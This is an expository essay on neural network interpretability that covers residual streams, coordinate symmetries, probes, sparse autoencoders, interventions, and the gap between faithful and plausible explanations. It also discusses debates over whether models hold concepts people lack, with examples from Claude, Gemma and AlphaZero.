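# Explaining a Neural Network's Hidden States and Weights to People, and Checking the Explanation

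## What hidden states and weights are, and who reads them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each list that a layer produces along the way is a hidden state, also called an activation. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer turns one hidden state into the next. A training program sets them by running the network on many examples and adjusting the weights little by little so that the outputs improve. Interpretability research tries to explain hidden states and weights in human concepts, meaning categories that people can learn, name and apply to new cases. Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that researchers produce them after training, for a model whose developers never required it to be explainable. That leaves open whether anyone can check such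 an explanation against the model's computation, or whether it only sounds right.

Two-digit addition is a small example of this difference. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. The first path handled the sum's rough size. In it, components that respond to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 fed a component for sums near 92. The second path handled only the last digit. One of its components worked like an entry in a memorized addition table, responding when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and favoring answers that end in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

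The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens. Schools teach that method, but the computation the researchers traced has no carrying step. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the explanation and the computation might differ because the model learned them in different ways. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide, and training kept whatever weights gave right answers.

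A person can follow either explanation of how Haiku got 95. The carrying explanation describes Haiku badly, though it describes school arithmetic well. The two-path explanation describes Haiku better, but it is also post-hoc and needs its own check, because Lindsey and colleagues drew it from a "replacement model" rather than directly from Haiku. The replacement model is a second network with 30 million components that approximates parts of the original and copies other parts exactly. They grouped and labeled the components by hand, and they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

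### Layers, the residual stream and the only reader

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. At the start it encodes little more than which token stands at that position. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result to what is already there:

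new state = old state + the layer's contribution

Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's, and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers process each vector separately using many simple units called neurons. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it a communication channel because it does no processing itself and every layer passes information through it. After the last layer, one more matrix of weights converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

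A model's weights stay the same for every input, while each input produces its own hidden states. An explanation of a hidden state therefore concerns what the model has computed about one input. Explaining weights is much more demanding because the explanation has to cover what the model would do with any input.

Researchers say a layer "reads" from the residual stream when it multiplies the vector by some of its weights, and "writes" when it adds its result back. Only the rest of the network reads a hidden state during training. Training scores only the final output, so it shapes a hidden state only through its effect on later computation. The usual training objective doesn't reward a hidden state for resembling anything a person would recognize. A model-native representation is a hidden state or set of weights in the form that the network computes with.

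That form is also crowded, because many neurons communicate through the residual stream's few entries. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. By Elhage and colleagues' count, the stream at layer 25 of a 50-layer model has 100 times as many neurons before it as it has entries, and 100 times as many after it. They also remark that when the equations for a transformer computation can be written in many equivalent forms, the form that is easiest to understand will probably differ from the one that takes the least compute to run.

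A language model has to match its numbers to human vocabulary in one place, the final conversion into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study from July 2026, works backward from that conversion. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in a hidden state that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. When the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared along these directions, followed some layers later by "seven". The model can report this part of its state when asked. According to Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), this part holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the internal activity. With it removed, the model still wrote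 fluently, but its multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing. The carrying story therefore doesn't prove that a model's reports about itself are always wrong, but most of the hidden state lies outside the part that a model reports well.

### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

Someone might try to read a hidden state by looking at its entries one at a time. Suppose the state has two entries, h = (3, 1), and the next step is linear, with readout w = (1, 2). This step multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 2 and adds the results, so the output is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. A person who watched the first entry over many inputs might decide that it measures, say, rough size.

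Now alter the weights that produce the state, so that every state comes out multiplied by the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. This matrix replaces the first entry by the sum of both and leaves the second alone, so the state becomes h′ = (4, 1). Multiply the readout by the inverse of A to compensate, and it becomes w′ = (1, 1). The output is 1×4 + 1×1 = 5, as before. Nothing depends on the particular numbers, since

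w′h′ = (wA⁻¹)(Ah) = wh

for every state h and every matrix A that has an inverse. The two networks agree on every possible input, yet the first holds a 3 where the second holds a 4. Where the next step is linear, then, a single coordinate has no fixed meaning. The networks have in common what the readout extracts from the state, and an explanation of either one has to be about that.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a real transformer with 200 million weights and 1,280 entries in its residual stream. Transformers rescale their vectors before each layer, so a matrix like A, which changes lengths unevenly, would not cancel out exactly, but a rotation can because it preserves lengths. The researchers first simplified the rescaling step so that it treats all directions alike, then multiplied a random rotation, or its reverse,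 into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The model's test loss, a measure of its prediction error, barely changed from about 3.02. Retraining the model from a different random start changes the loss by much more.

Trained transformers do have special coordinates, meaning entries in the hidden state that sometimes take extreme values. In larger models, some entries reach 20 times the size of any other. Caples and Neuhaus suspected that these entries come from Adam, the standard training algorithm, which keeps separate statistics for each coordinate. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports their test on a model with 12 million weights that learned to write children's stories, in which a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such entries. They trained the model once with Adam and once with SGD, a simpler algorithm that has no preferred directions. They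 then measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few extreme values dominate a list. It passed 100 under Adam and stayed near zero under SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. An entry can therefore stand out because of how the optimizer works, whether or not it stands for a concept.

Networks are not linear throughout, however, which limits this freedom. Between matrix multiplications, a layer applies a simple function to each entry separately. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Multiplying by A first gives (0, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). No later matrix can turn (0, 0) back into (1, 0), so no adjustment of the following weights will undo A. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey,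 Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which matrices each such function permits. With no function in between, any invertible matrix will do. ReLU allows only reordering the entries and rescaling each by a positive number. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, allows only reordering.

They also tried it on a five-layer image classifier. At a chosen layer they applied either a change that ReLU permits or a random rotation, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest. The network recovered much better from the permitted change. So there is some reason to treat a single neuron behind a ReLU as a natural unit of the computation, but very little reason to treat a single entry of the residual stream as one. Even for neurons, the case is weak if a unit is supposed to match one human concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable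 Features in Language Models* (2023) calls it a key challenge that neurons are often "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

The numbers in a network's hidden states and weights come without labels, so people have to supply a mapping, a rule that assigns human concepts, words or steps of an algorithm to those states or weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two approaches. Researchers can start from a concept and look for the part of the network that represents it, or they can split the network into parts and ask what each part does.

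A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one chosen concept from hidden states. The researcher collects states from inputs with known labels and fits a readout much like w above, except that the network itself never uses this one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) applies probes to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while it adds three long numbers. One probe reads the carry coming in from the previous column, another reads the column's own sum, and another reads the digit that the model goes on to write. The arithmetic becomes readable abruptly partway through the layers, and the model appears to resolve the column sum and the carry together. This model's states therefore do contain a carry, on sums much longer than 36+59. A probe maps hidden states to a concept fixed in advance, so it cannot find a concept that nobody thought to test for. Its success shows that the information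 is present, but not that later layers use it.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the network's hidden states and rewrites each one as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. It is trained to keep the sum close to the original state and the amounts of the entries small, which pushes most of the amounts to zero. For example, suppose the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them. The state (3, 1) from before equals 3 of the first plus 1 of the second, a total of 4. It also equals 2 of the first plus about 1.41 of the diagonal, a total of 3.41. Both sums are exact, but the penalty on amounts selects the second because the researcher chose to prefer short descriptions. Researchers call the dictionary entries features, a word they also use more broadly for any property of the input that a model is thought to represent. The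 features have no names at first. To name one, a person or another model looks at the texts on which it is active and guesses what they have in common. The components in Haiku's addition came from a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the output of the MLP layers instead of the state itself.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a hidden state, made to see how the output changes. The researcher runs the model up to some layer, removes one direction from the hidden state, may add another, and then runs the remaining layers. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that Haiku's table entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in an academic citation, where the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so finding the year, 1995, again involves adding 36 and 59. When they replaced the entry with the one for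 "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected from the label. In a similar case from Anthropic's later work, Claude answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but answers 6 when researchers replace the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant".

This kind of mapping links a part of the state to its effect, and it is valuable largely because the effect can contradict the label. The results still need careful interpretation, because the method Lindsey and colleagues used guarantees some internal effects whether or not the explanation is right. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. Varying one thing at a time also helps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) has models continue written column additions in which the incoming carry can change while the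 remaining arithmetic stays fixed. Researchers can use such problems to test for causal abstraction, in which changes to a step of an algorithm and changes to a part of the network have matching effects.

### Interpretable to whom, and for what

Interpretability makes more sense as a relation between an explanation, a reader and a purpose than as a property of the model alone. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) give the extreme case of a printout of every weight and activation, which follows the network's decision process exactly but which no person can use for all but trivial problems. They also note that the explanation needed depends on the application. When a service robot takes an odd route, its owner may need only an explanation that is easy to accept and fits what the robot does. Investigators asking why a self-driving car did what it did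 need to know the process that actually produced the decision. Sharkey and colleagues include purpose in their definition of understanding a network, which is the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or reach some other practical goal.

According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), people use explanations to learn something, check whether the explainer has understood, correct the explainer, assign blame, and justify or persuade. An explanation can justify or persuade very well and still be useless for the other purposes.

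In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones, and much later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Haiku's story about carrying the 1 is highly plausible but, as far as the tracing can be trusted, unfaithful. This does no harm when the task is a sum. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasons. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none.

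Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinion of an explanation is no evidence of its faithfulness, because anyone who could see how the model worked would not have needed the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. Their example is an imaginary system that claims to highlight the words behind a model's answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the answers. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same tests to models advertised as interpretable by design, because that claim also needs checking.

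They think complete faithfulness is too much to ask, because an explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out and so will differ from the model on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a recent paper on sentence descriptions of hidden states, adopts this graded view and adds that a check is useful only if it could have refuted the explanation.

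Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard account of a model's "reasoning process", so what an explanation should be faithful to is less settled than the definition suggests. They found that some work in the field assumes two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. This seems right for the networks with h = (3, 1) and h′ = (4, 1), which differ only in how they represent the same thing. But it seems wrong for addition, where a program that carries the 1 could agree on every sum with a program that combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. Most people would still say that the two programs add in different ways.

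Another model can also read hidden states. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another that had been trained separately. They allowed only the changes that ReLU permits between the two, which are reordering and rescaling the hidden state's coordinates. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about ten percent. The second network could therefore use the first one's hidden states after very little translation, though no person learned anything from the exchange. An explanation could likewise be readable by another model but not by people, even if it consisted of sentences in a private code.

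### Four positions

Researchers can accept all of this and still disagree about what to expect from explanations. Some think trained networks contain mechanisms that people can recover and describe in human terms, as with Haiku's two paths, and that researchers just need better tools. Others think capable models compute with concepts that people do not have, so translating them into existing human vocabulary will leave out part of what matters. A third group distrusts any explanation fitted to a finished model and wants developers to build the explanation in during training. A fourth judges an explanation by what it helps people do, such as predict, correct or control the model, whether or not it is the one true description of what happens inside.

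## The view that networks contain explanations people can recover

Realists about neural networks think that training builds a mechanism inside a model, and that researchers discover this mechanism much as biologists discovered how cells work. On this view, an explanation is right or wrong about something that existed before anyone studied it. Many researchers work from roughly this view. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), they assume that a network's activations encode the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine those variables in circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms people can describe at some level.

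### Reading an algorithm from the weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated an earlier version of this view as three claims, which they called "deliberately speculative". The first was that networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can rigorously study and understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different models, though they had only anecdotal evidence for this.

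Their most thorough case is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves. Each neuron prefers a curve at one angle, and together they cover all angles. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one neuron, it gradually stopped responding and the next one started. The weights suggest how this works. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors through a 5×5 grid of weights, and the positive weights form a curve. So the neuron responds to short pieces of line that run in the right direction at each point along its preferred curve. The researchers then set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the result behaved much like the original. This is a demanding check because a badly mistaken account would probably not have produced a working copy.

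People already had the concept of a curve, but the same network also contains neurons that nobody had expected, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. The researchers were confused at first, but later concluded that the pattern helps the network find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. This may be the more important example for a realist, because people learned the concept from the network.

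Olah and colleagues also found that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to explain. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. They hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" such neurons, which sparse autoencoders now attempt to do. After thousands of hours of looking, they believed that the typical neuron was understandable, or that some other direction was if the neuron was not. This impression came mostly from one image model, and even the curve detectors had many small incoming weights whose role they did not know.

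### The ur-explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to explain why interpretability research should work. They hold what they call the Explanatory View: the mechanism that produces a network's output is already an implicit explanation of that output, and interpretability extracts that explanation. They reject the picture of a network as an oracle that gives predictions without reasons.

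Proponents of this view start from structure, by which they mean compressibility. An equation and the starting conditions are enough to calculate a pendulum's position at any moment, so nobody needs to store every position. Training data come from a world with regularities like this and inherit some of them. A network that only memorized its training data would fail on new inputs, so one that does well on them has learned some of the regularities. These learned regularities are structure inside the network that accounts for its behavior.

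They define the ur-explanation (from the German prefix for "original") as the idealized explanation of a model's behavior on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures the model has learned. It consists of computations over representations. They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, so that a probe could read it. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. And the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so that putting it where it doesn't belong causes a predictable mistake. Claude's wrong answer after researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" is one such mistake.

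Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that every ur-explanation will be interesting. If a model has memorized some answers or relies on faulty shortcuts, the ur-explanation describes that memorization or those shortcuts.

### Same outputs, different steps

Suppose that a three-layer network sorts four numbers, and that researchers can read the partly sorted list from its hidden state after each layer. One explanation says that it sorts by selection: each layer finds the smallest number not yet in place and swaps it into the next position. Another says that it sorts by insertion: each layer takes the next number and moves it left to where it belongs among those already sorted. For the input (4, 3, 1, 2), the two explanations predict these states:

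| After layer | Selection | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3, 4, 2) | (3, 4, 1, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 2, 4, 3) | (1, 3, 4, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 2, 3, 4) |

Both explanations are behaviorally faithful, meaning that they give the same outputs as the network, for every list of four numbers, so no test of outputs could distinguish them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as how closely the intermediate states that an explanation predicts, sᵢ, match the network's own states, xᵢ, at each layer i, for inputs from a stated distribution. If the hidden states match the right-hand column, only the insertion explanation is explanatorily faithful. The layer at which a state appears matters because the list (1, 3, 4, 2) is in both columns, so finding it somewhere in the network would do little to distinguish the explanations.

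The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyze a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, which here is putting numbers in order. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, which is where selection and insertion differ. The implementation level covers how physical parts carry out those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at the algorithmic level. Researchers already know nearly everything about the implementation, since they can record every multiplication for a given input. Such a record amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output, but it is no more useful to a person than Sheh and Monteath's printout.

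The definition depends on layers being the right places to compare, and they may not be. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) that a computation can sometimes be rewritten to use fewer or more layers. If a network performed two insertions in one layer, the insertion explanation would fail a strict layer-by-layer comparison even though it had the algorithm right. They propose dividing the model into functional parts, which need not coincide with layers. Someone who has only the explanation of a part should be able to reconstruct what that part does, within an error the researcher sets in advance. This removes the dependence on layers, but the researcher still has to find the right parts.

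### Four requirements

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four requirements:

- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself. The surrounding system, such as the program that picks words from the network's scores or gives it tools, is a separate matter. Reading a model's written reasoning therefore doesn't qualify.
- **Ontic.** The things it mentions exist. An explanation on which the aether pushed a pen off a desk has causes and effects in order, but there is no aether.
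- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but gives no steps. A correlation between ice cream sales and shark attacks gives no steps either.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues' two-path explanation of Haiku's addition is falsifiable, since their test on the journal citation could have contradicted it. It is less clear whether the explanation is ontic, because someone still has to show that Haiku itself contains anything corresponding to the replacement model's components. Restricting explanations to the model is also limiting because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede, understanding one network may not explain a system in which many copies of it work together.

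### The argument from success

Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that there may be no clear test of whether a feature is real. Instead, they offer a version of the No Miracles Argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend scientific realism. For example, theories that mention electrons make accurate new predictions. Their success would be a miracle if they were far from the truth, so they are probably close to the truth and electrons probably exist.

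They apply their version of the argument twice. First, they treat a network as the theory. The network predicts well on new data, which would be miraculous if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. Second, they treat the researcher's explanation as the theory and the network as the world. If the explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations meet Harding's conditions under intervention, then the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

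The second use seems stronger to me than the first, because a researcher can actually check an explanation against the network at each step.

The first step is to infer good internal structure from good performance. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a case where that step fails. They started with a small network that draws a nearly symmetric skull by turning each pixel's coordinates into a color. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had bred the network over many generations by choosing images they liked. The researchers then used ordinary gradient descent to train a second network of the same shape to draw the same skull.

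The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their hidden states look different. In the bred network, the symmetry appears early and persists, and changing a single weight can resize the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides match only at the final layer, after twelve layers of patchwork, and changing single weights distorts the face. Viewing the hidden states in different coordinates did not reveal an underlying order.

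This is a toy example, and the network was trained on every pixel, so it never had to generalize in the way Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument requires. The network also has an ur-explanation, though a long and messy one. Success may well show that a network contains something to explain, but the explanation may still be too long for a person to grasp.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Realists therefore need a further assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behavior of an intelligence that contains implicit explanatory knowledge, provided it falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". Under both forms, people may need time, good explanations, and memory aids to learn the model's concepts. The principle rules out a large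 or important set of "alien concepts" that a model relies on but nobody could ever learn.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture and say they give no arguments for its truth. They don't define the complexity class or say how to measure "most". Their main analogy is that any universal computer can simulate any other, and perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise explain one another. But a person with enough time and paper could simulate a network by hand and understand nothing about it, so the analogy gives the conjecture little support without an account of what understanding adds to simulation.

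They do suggest that people could read an understandable explanation, and that its length would grow more slowly than the number of weights. The limit on length is weak. For a model with a trillion weights, an explanation whose length grew as the square root of the number of weights would have a million symbols, about as many as a long novel. An explanation that grew as the 0.9th power would have some 63 billion symbols and still meet the limit.

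The best support for this view so far comes from individual successes, such as the high-low frequency detectors, which people could understand after studying them. These successes are a biased sample, because researchers mostly publish the mechanisms they managed to understand. If different models and people tend to arrive at the same concepts, that would also support the view.

Gauderis and colleagues treat the weak principle as a prior belief and describe how it could be wrong. They look for a way to rewrite a model in simpler parts without changing what it does, favoring the kinds of parts that researchers expect to be interpretable. If no such rewriting exists, the belief is wrong for that model. This would be hard to establish in practice, since a poor search could miss a rewriting that does exist. If even the weak principle were false, people would be living among machines whose knowledge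 they could not share. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a convincing case against it should lead researchers to reconsider working on mechanistic interpretability.

### One true explanation, or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that explanations are theory-laden, meaning that they depend on the concepts and assumptions of whoever produces them. Even someone who uses a sparse autoencoder, which seems to rely only on data, has assumed that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. Explanations are also value-laden, because they depend on what people want them for. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

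In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that copying activations from one run of a model into another can give different results depending on how the researcher corrupted the input and which effect they measured. They advise researchers to treat even the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis to test.

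None of this refutes realism by itself. Two maps of a city can both be accurate and still differ because one is for drivers and the other for plumbers. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the ur-explanation as an *idealized explanation*, and they also say that the ideal explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. If it does, each interpreter may have a different ur-explanation. The complete record of a network's arithmetic is the same for every interpreter, but it belongs to the implementation level, which is not where they look for explanations.

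They nevertheless conclude that the ur-explanation is unique. The appendix that should establish this gives the two No Miracles arguments and then includes uniqueness in the conclusion without a separate step to support it. The two arguments don't show uniqueness, because if two explanations predict a network's activations equally well, the success of each is equally good evidence that it is close to the truth.

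Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, would drop the search for "the One True Decomposition". Biologists explain a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism and explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels, without treating either level as the real one. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder may split a feature into several finer ones when researchers change its settings, which doesn't necessarily make either result wrong. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

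A realist can accept several levels, because explanations at different levels can all be true together. Rivals at the same level are harder to accommodate: our sorting network cannot work by selection and by insertion at the same layers. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a real dispute of this kind, in which two teams gave mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model. They propose to settle such disputes by comparing virtues such as simplicity and success on new data. One of these virtues is being "hard to vary", which an explanation E has if no small change to it would increase

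log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

This would rule out explanations with needless additions. But a function can have several local peaks, so two quite different explanations could both be hard to vary. A realist might do better to give up uniqueness and keep the more modest claim that, once the level, the inputs and the required precision are fixed, people can still use the network's own states to prove an explanation wrong.

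## The view that models have concepts people lack

Realists expect that people can understand most of what a network has learned, though they may have to learn an unfamiliar concept first, as researchers did with the high-low frequency detectors. Other researchers think that capable models contain many such concepts, and that describing them in existing words will produce mistaken explanations. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They call the set of human concepts H and the set of machine concepts M. Researchers often search models for concepts that belong to both sets, but those in M − H, which machines have and people lack, may matter more.

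Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim take their main example from the game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a top professional, and its 37th move in the second game surprised the experts. The three researchers suggest that AlphaGo had recognized some general pattern on the board that human players had not thought of. Nobody has yet worked out what it was.

Existing words can fail to describe a model's concept in two ways. There may be no word for it, so people have to repeat a long description whenever they discuss it. Or a familiar word may fit just well enough to mislead. For example, in 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim prefer to say that it responds to sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that this concept probably differs from sentiment in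 ways nobody has studied.

They conclude that explaining a model is a communication problem, and that people should solve it as they usually do, by coining words (neologisms). A useful word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A full wiring diagram is too detailed. Biologists have one for the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the animal well. The statement "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too general, because it tells a player little about the next move.

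Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between human and model concepts should widen as models improve, because superhuman systems will do things that people don't yet know how to do. They are replying to the objection that better models will converge on human concepts. Their argument isn't conclusive, because a machine could also outplay people by calculating further with familiar concepts. Researchers have to measure how much human and model concepts overlap.

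### Teaching a model a new word

A language model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To add a word, researchers add one more vector, which can start as a copy of the vector for an unrelated word. They then write prompts that use the new word and pair each prompt with an answer that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new vector, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word isn't used.

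Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained 4,096 numbers per word in this way. Let g(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer y. They minimized

−log σ(β[g(chosen) − g(rejected)]) − log σ(β g(chosen))

where σ is the sigmoid and β is 0.2. The first term falls as the model comes to prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one. The second falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, so the model can't succeed just by making the rejected answer even less likely. Before training, both values of g are zero and the loss is about 1.39. If g reaches 10 for the chosen answer and −10 for the rejected one, the loss drops to about 0.15.

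Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim taught Google's Gemma a new word for keeping to a requested length. When they asked in ordinary English for 400 to 600 words, or for 600 to 1,000, Gemma never complied on their test questions. It complied much more often when they replaced "ensure" in the request with the new word.

Their second word meant something like "varied". They tested it by having Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9 over and over. Random guessing finds the number within 10 tries 69 percent of the time. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even with 100 tries it found the number only about 20 percent of the time, close to the 2 in 9 chance that the number was 5 or 7. With the new word in the prompt, the guesses varied much more and the success rate rose sharply.

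Both of these words taught the model a human concept. Explaining a model requires words that teach people the model's concepts, and the researchers tried one. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word, good_M, on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. A request for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe produced an effusive recipe, and a request for an "extremely not good_M" one produced a refusal on safety grounds. On average, Gemma scored its answers to the first kind of request 3.8 out of 5 and its answers to the second kind 3.2. The difference is modest, and people can describe both the effusive recipe and the refusal in ordinary English.

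### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small Gemma model new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. On average, the words moved the model 92 percent of the way from its usual behavior to the behavior in the training examples. The researchers then asked the model what the words meant, although they had never trained it on definitions. It described "wrong" answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

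A model might make up such a definition, so the researchers tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and checking whether it had the same effect. Another model condensed the answers to a questionnaire into a single description, and these descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap on average. For the new word that meant using "like" a lot, the description closed only 32 percent, while the word itself closed 103 percent. English can easily express "use the word 'like' often", so this failure came from the self-report rather than a lack of vocabulary.

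The model listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that stands for single-sentence answers. When the researchers used a plain English prompt to ask for "a lack answer", the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from a larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes both models answer more briefly, though people don't use it to mean brevity. This supports the warning about misleading words, since a reader who saw "lack" in a model's account of itself would assume the usual English meaning.

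For concepts that people can already express, a new word may add little. Park and colleagues found that their word for short answers closed 95.5 percent of the gap on a Mistral model, while a plain English instruction closed 94.8 percent. For answers suited to children, the English instruction closed 85.7 percent and the new word 69.2 percent. Concepts with no short English name are a fairer test of the view. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. The word worked 67 percent of the time, while giving the model five examples worked 28 percent of the time.

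Some existing words help a model more than their definitions do. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, gave several models three examples of the logical operation XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the word "XOR" improved accuracy substantially more than adding a written definition. "XNOR", a much rarer word for the opposite operation, didn't help. They note that a new word can work only if the frozen model already has the circuits for the task. This limit is an advantage for interpretability, because whatever the word brings out was already in the model.

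A word can produce the right behavior without being a faithful explanation, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that neologisms do not solve this problem. They count a word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful.

### Looking for new chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a better place to look for M − H than Gemma because it plays chess at a superhuman level and learned by playing against itself. Many of its concepts are still familiar to people. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could predict many human chess concepts from its hidden states, although it was not trained on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through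 concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

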